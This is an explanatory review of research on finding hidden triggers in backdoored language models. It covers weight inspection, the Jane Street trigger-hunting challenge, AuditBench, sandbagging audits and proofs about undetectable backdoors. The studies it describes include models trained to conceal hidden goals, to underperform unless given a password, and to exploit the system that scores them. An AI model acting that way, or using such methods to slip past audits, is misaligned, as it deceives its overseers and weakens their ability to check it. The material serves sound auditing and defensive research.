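Microsoft's Lazarus work, from November 2026, shows why inspecting the weights can help when activations don't. In the models it covers, someone has edited individual neurons that stay near zero on clean inputs, so an auditor who watches activations on those inputs sees almost nothing. The edits are in the weights whether or not the trigger is present. Inspecting the weights flagged 91.4% of the edited test checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the unedited ones.

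This method is more useful when edited models are common. If one checkpoint in 100 has been tampered with, inspecting 10,000 would flag about 91 of the 100 edited ones and 960 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 9% of the flags would be correct. If half had been tampered with, about 90% of the flags would be correct. A flag also doesn't identify the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark covering several kinds of attack, similarly found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the hidden behavior.

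## Searches by people who did not know the trigger, and proven limits

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find hidden triggers in four language models. Contestants could download the weights but got no triggered prompts or description of the hidden behavior, much like an auditor of an unfamiliar model. The warm-up model had 7 billion parameters, small enough for a well-equipped hobbyist to run. The other three had 671 billion each. For these, Jane Street also offered an online service that returned answers and internal activations, subject to a daily quota.

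About 100 people entered Jane Street's challenge. The company announced the results in May, and two contestants reported them in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and Kruger's *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026).

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behavior | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | Spells out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 people |
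| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | Works out the next board, cell by cell | Three people |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody |

(The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive.)

Another contestant's account, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, includes a few tests of model 1's trigger. The model played the game when the prompt was a bare grid of "O" and ".", but not when the grid used "X" instead of "O" or when the words "Solve this" came first. So the trigger seems to need the right characters and no words before the grid. Masking can't reveal the second condition.

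### Searching one token at a time

One contestant, fremko, directly tested whether a token-by-token search can find a trigger with several parts. In *Warmup task*, fremko first identified the warm-up model as a modified version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then fed every token in the vocabulary to both versions and measured how much their MLP activations differed. No token clearly stood out.

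To find out what that meant, fremko trained another copy of Qwen with three known triggers and repeated the search. Two were single emojis, and both ranked in the top 0.3% of tokens. The third was a four-word nonsense phrase, 11 tokens long. Its tokens averaged a score of 0.91, against a median of 0.87, so they did not stand out from ordinary tokens. fremko concluded that the warm-up trigger must be a sequence of several tokens, which fits the official answer.

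This was one model with three triggers, but the result matches what the product example predicts. It also extends that prediction slightly, because the search measured internal activations rather than answers, and the pieces of the phrase had almost no effect even on the activations.

### Amplifying the change in the weights

Comparing the warm-up model with the original Qwen was more productive. Several contestants exaggerated the difference between the two sets of weights:

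$$W(\alpha)=W_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(W-W_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the warm-up model. With $\alpha$ between about 3 and 5, the model recited the golden ratio without being given the trigger. At $\alpha=10$, it produced mostly gibberish.

A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose training changed one layer by $\Delta W=u\,v^{\top}$, where $v$ is a direction that detects the trigger and $u$ is one that promotes the hidden behavior. For an activation $h$, the change adds

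$$\alpha\,\Delta W\,h=\alpha\,(v\cdot h)\,u$$

to the layer's output. If $v\cdot h$ is 1 on triggered prompts and 0.2 on clean ones, then $\alpha=5$ gives a clean prompt the same push that the trigger normally provides. If $v\cdot h$ is exactly 0 on clean prompts, no value of $\alpha$ has any effect. Amplification therefore depends on a detector that responds slightly to ordinary text. (The real change was spread over all 28 layers, so the effects would compound.)

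Amplification reveals the hidden output but not the trigger. Because the output was the golden ratio, some contestants guessed that the trigger involved another mathematical constant. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account of a two-person attempt, describes a gradient-guided token search for prompts that produce the golden ratio. The search found working strings of two, three, five and eight tokens, all containing "pi". The best single token was a form of "pi", but it didn't produce the golden ratio.

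The search succeeded because the model had learned a looser rule than Jane Street intended. Jane Street acknowledged that general mentions of pi often set off the behavior. The exact digits may hardly work. In ricsonc's support thread, *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a contestant reported trying the first 11 to 16 digits of pi and getting the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 samples. If the model had learned to respond only to all 15 digits together, partial matches would have given no signal to guide the search.

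### Reading the trigger's ingredients from the weights

The large models were too expensive for most people to amplify. But the weights can also be analyzed without running the model, and this exposed the backdoor in model 1. Jane Street had changed only the attention layers. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes splitting the change in each layer into its main directions and listing the tokens whose embeddings align best with them. In layers 3 to 5, tokens containing "O" and ".O" stood out. The contestant gave the lists to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds, and a test prompt confirmed it. According to Kruger, Jane Street named this kind of analysis one of three winning approaches.

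The analysis scores each token separately, but it still helped find a trigger that depends on how tokens are arranged. When a behavior needs several conditions, marginal scores on a clean prompt are zero, but the weights must still detect the individual parts of the trigger. The list of scored tokens didn't include their arrangement, and finding it took a good guess and a few test prompts.

It also took luck to notice the right tokens. Kruger's analysis of model 1 also produced many "." and "O" tokens, but Kruger chose "October" and discarded the others as noise because such characters are common. A similar analysis of the same model in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* suggested a theme of clean energy. The method produced mostly junk on the warm-up model.

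### Convincing false triggers

In March, Kruger claimed to have solved all three large models, but all three answers were wrong. The proposed trigger for model 1 was a system message giving the date as October 2025. With that message, the model agreed to repeat a hostile sentence 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months and years did not have this effect. Kruger published a retraction on the day the results came out, attributing the behavior to the model's tendency to adopt a suggested role.

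Kruger had logged more than 5,000 test prompts. If one harmless prompt in a thousand turned a refusal into compliance, that many tests would produce about five apparent triggers.

A second false trigger looked even more like a conjunction. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya asked model 1 to write a login function. The model normally hashed the password, but it compared plain-text passwords after the system message "Current year: 2025." The effect disappeared if the sentence was in the user's message, lacked the colon or gave the year as 2026. Its resemblance to the year trigger in Sleeper Agents may have made it more persuasive. But "Hello." as a system message had the same effect, and the contestant later accepted in a write-up that the year message was not the official trigger.

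These controls show that small changes in wording affect the answer, but not that anyone planted the effect. A model that is almost undecided between two ways of writing a function might switch after any small change. Measuring logits would help distinguish a planted trigger from a near tie. The planted triggers that Zeng and colleagues measured moved the logits by 15 to 27, whereas a fraction of a logit can change the answer in a near tie.

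*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports stronger controls. Its proposed triggers make the large models repeat particular words, and the search found no reliable triggers for the same outputs in the original model. The search also failed when the outputs were swapped between models. Even so, the proposed answer for model 1 doesn't match the official one, and Jane Street hasn't confirmed the other two. It is unclear, according to the account, whether the triggers are the real ones. Fine-tuning can change a model in ways nobody intended, so behavior absent from the original model is not necessarily the planted backdoor.

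Kruger believes that amplifying model 1 would have clearly revealed the Game of Life. The two-person team amplified the large models and got endless repetition and encyclopedic text in several languages. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* suggests the reason may be that changes to attention affect where information goes, so amplifying them may not bring out the hidden output.

### Auditing exercises

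Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled blind search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, failed. The behavior appeared in response to ordinary requests, without a secret trigger, so the teams could observe it before they understood it.

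In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit having it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

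| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, which generated many varied prompts, the same three prompting techniques did no better than chat alone. Honesty steering did harm because models often produced false confessions, and the agent followed up on them.

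One of the hidden behaviors needed two broad conditions at once. The model gave only positive feedback when the user was a researcher at Anthropic and there was some work to comment on. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the tools that read or changed the model's activations helped. Three of those tools used activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't meet both conditions.

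Having the model write the user's messages revealed the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent could test that condition without having to search for it. As with Microsoft's scanner, the model leaked the condition from its training data. This method works less well on models better trained against disclosure. On the most difficult group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

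Human auditors did worse against an active opponent. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two using transcripts, prompting and probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. The first team had given the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, which caused false alarms.

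Here the hidden behavior appeared whenever the trigger was missing, so the auditors saw it constantly. They couldn't tell it apart from a lack of ability because the opponents had trained the models to imitate a weaker one. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two of five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too. A developer can therefore use such training to remove this kind of behavior without being able to prove it was there.

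### A condition in plain sight that gradients can't reach

All of these models acquired their hidden behavior through training. For an earlier puzzle, Jane Street designed a network by hand that outputs 0 for almost every input. It calculates the MD5 hash of the input, a 16-byte fingerprint, and compares it with a stored value. If $h_b$ is byte $b$ of the hash and $s_b$ is the stored byte, the last layers calculate

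$$t_b=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_b-s_b+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_b-s_b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_b-s_b-1)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. For whole numbers, $t_b$ is 1 if the bytes match and 0 otherwise. The output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{b=1}^{16}t_b-15\Big)$$

which is 1 only if all 16 bytes match. This is a strict AND with *k* = 16. If 14 or fewer match, the output is flat and its gradient is exactly zero.

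Reading the sum before the final ReLU wouldn't help either. It would show how many bytes match, but changing one letter of the input scrambles the whole hash, so an input with three matching bytes is no closer to the answer than one with none.

Yet the stored hash can be read from the biases of the second-to-last layer. A student named Alex worked out what the last two layers do, then spent days trying to solve the rest as a system of equations. He reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver never finished. He then noticed that the layer widths repeat 32 times, guessed that the network computes a standard hash function, and identified it as MD5 by comparing outputs.

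Alex still had to find an input with the right hash. Jane Street had left hints that it was two English words, and he found them by trying pairs from a large word list. A list of 10,000 words, which turned out to be too short, gives 100 million pairs, which a computer can easily check. Searching for a long random input would have been infeasible because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible hashes. An auditor reading the weights would have learned that a secret condition existed but not how to meet it.

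### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can do better than a stored hash. Their first construction works for any classifier. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and if so changes its answer. Anyone can check a signature, but producing one requires a secret key. If secure signatures exist, as cryptographers generally assume, no efficient procedure that only queries the original and altered models can find an input on which they differ.

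A valid signature is an extreme conjunctive trigger, because a nearly correct one has no effect. Each message also needs a different signature, so an auditor who captured one triggered input could not use it to make others. But this guarantee covers only auditors who query the model. Someone who read the weights might recognize the signature check, as Alex recognized MD5.

The second construction also withstands inspection of the weights, but it covers only simple models that begin with a layer of random features. The attacker changes only how the random numbers are chosen. If certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one, even with the full weights and the training data. For one type of model, the problem is related to lattice cryptography, and for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, it is finding a sparse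 pattern hidden in random data. Neither proof covers the weights of a transformer.

### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, studied a game that is more favorable to the defender. The trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker must change the model's answer on that input while leaving its answers on almost all others the same. The defender then receives the model and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

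With unlimited computation, the defender can win if the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs. The threshold depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, a measure of how many different rules the class can express. The defender trains a new model on random inputs labeled by the suspicious one. If the backdoor affects one input in a billion, a million training examples have only a 0.1% chance of including an affected one. The new model will therefore probably give the original answer on the trigger, and its disagreement with the suspicious model exposes the backdoor.

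This defense is also efficient for any class of models that a computer can learn efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists for programs in general, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that if two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart.

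Decision trees are easier to defend than to learn. Each path through a tree is an AND of the conditions along it. If inputs are random strings of bits, a rare trigger has to be at the end of an unusually long path, so the defender can look for one by counting the conditions on each input's path. Transformers don't have paths that can be read this way.

### How far the theorems apply to trained triggers

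The signature backdoor requires an attacker to build the signature check into the model. Ordinary training on poisoned examples would probably not produce one, because training follows gradients too, and a nearly correct signature provides no gradient toward a correct one. The warm-up model failed to learn even 15 fixed digits precisely. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems therefore limit what an auditor can promise about a model from an untrusted source, but they don't imply that fine-tuned triggers will be impossible to find.

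Christiano and colleagues' positive results don't transfer easily either. Real attackers choose their triggers, such as a company name or a deployment tag, rather than drawing them at random from ordinary prompts. Relearning a large language model from its own answers would also take a lot of compute, and the copy might not be accurate enough. Even a successful defense would check only one prompt at a time, so it would not reveal the trigger to an auditor in advance.

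A backdoor can defeat auditors in practice without cryptography. Jane Street trained its large models instead of wiring them by hand, and contestants found only one of the three triggers, even though they could compare the weights with those of the original model.
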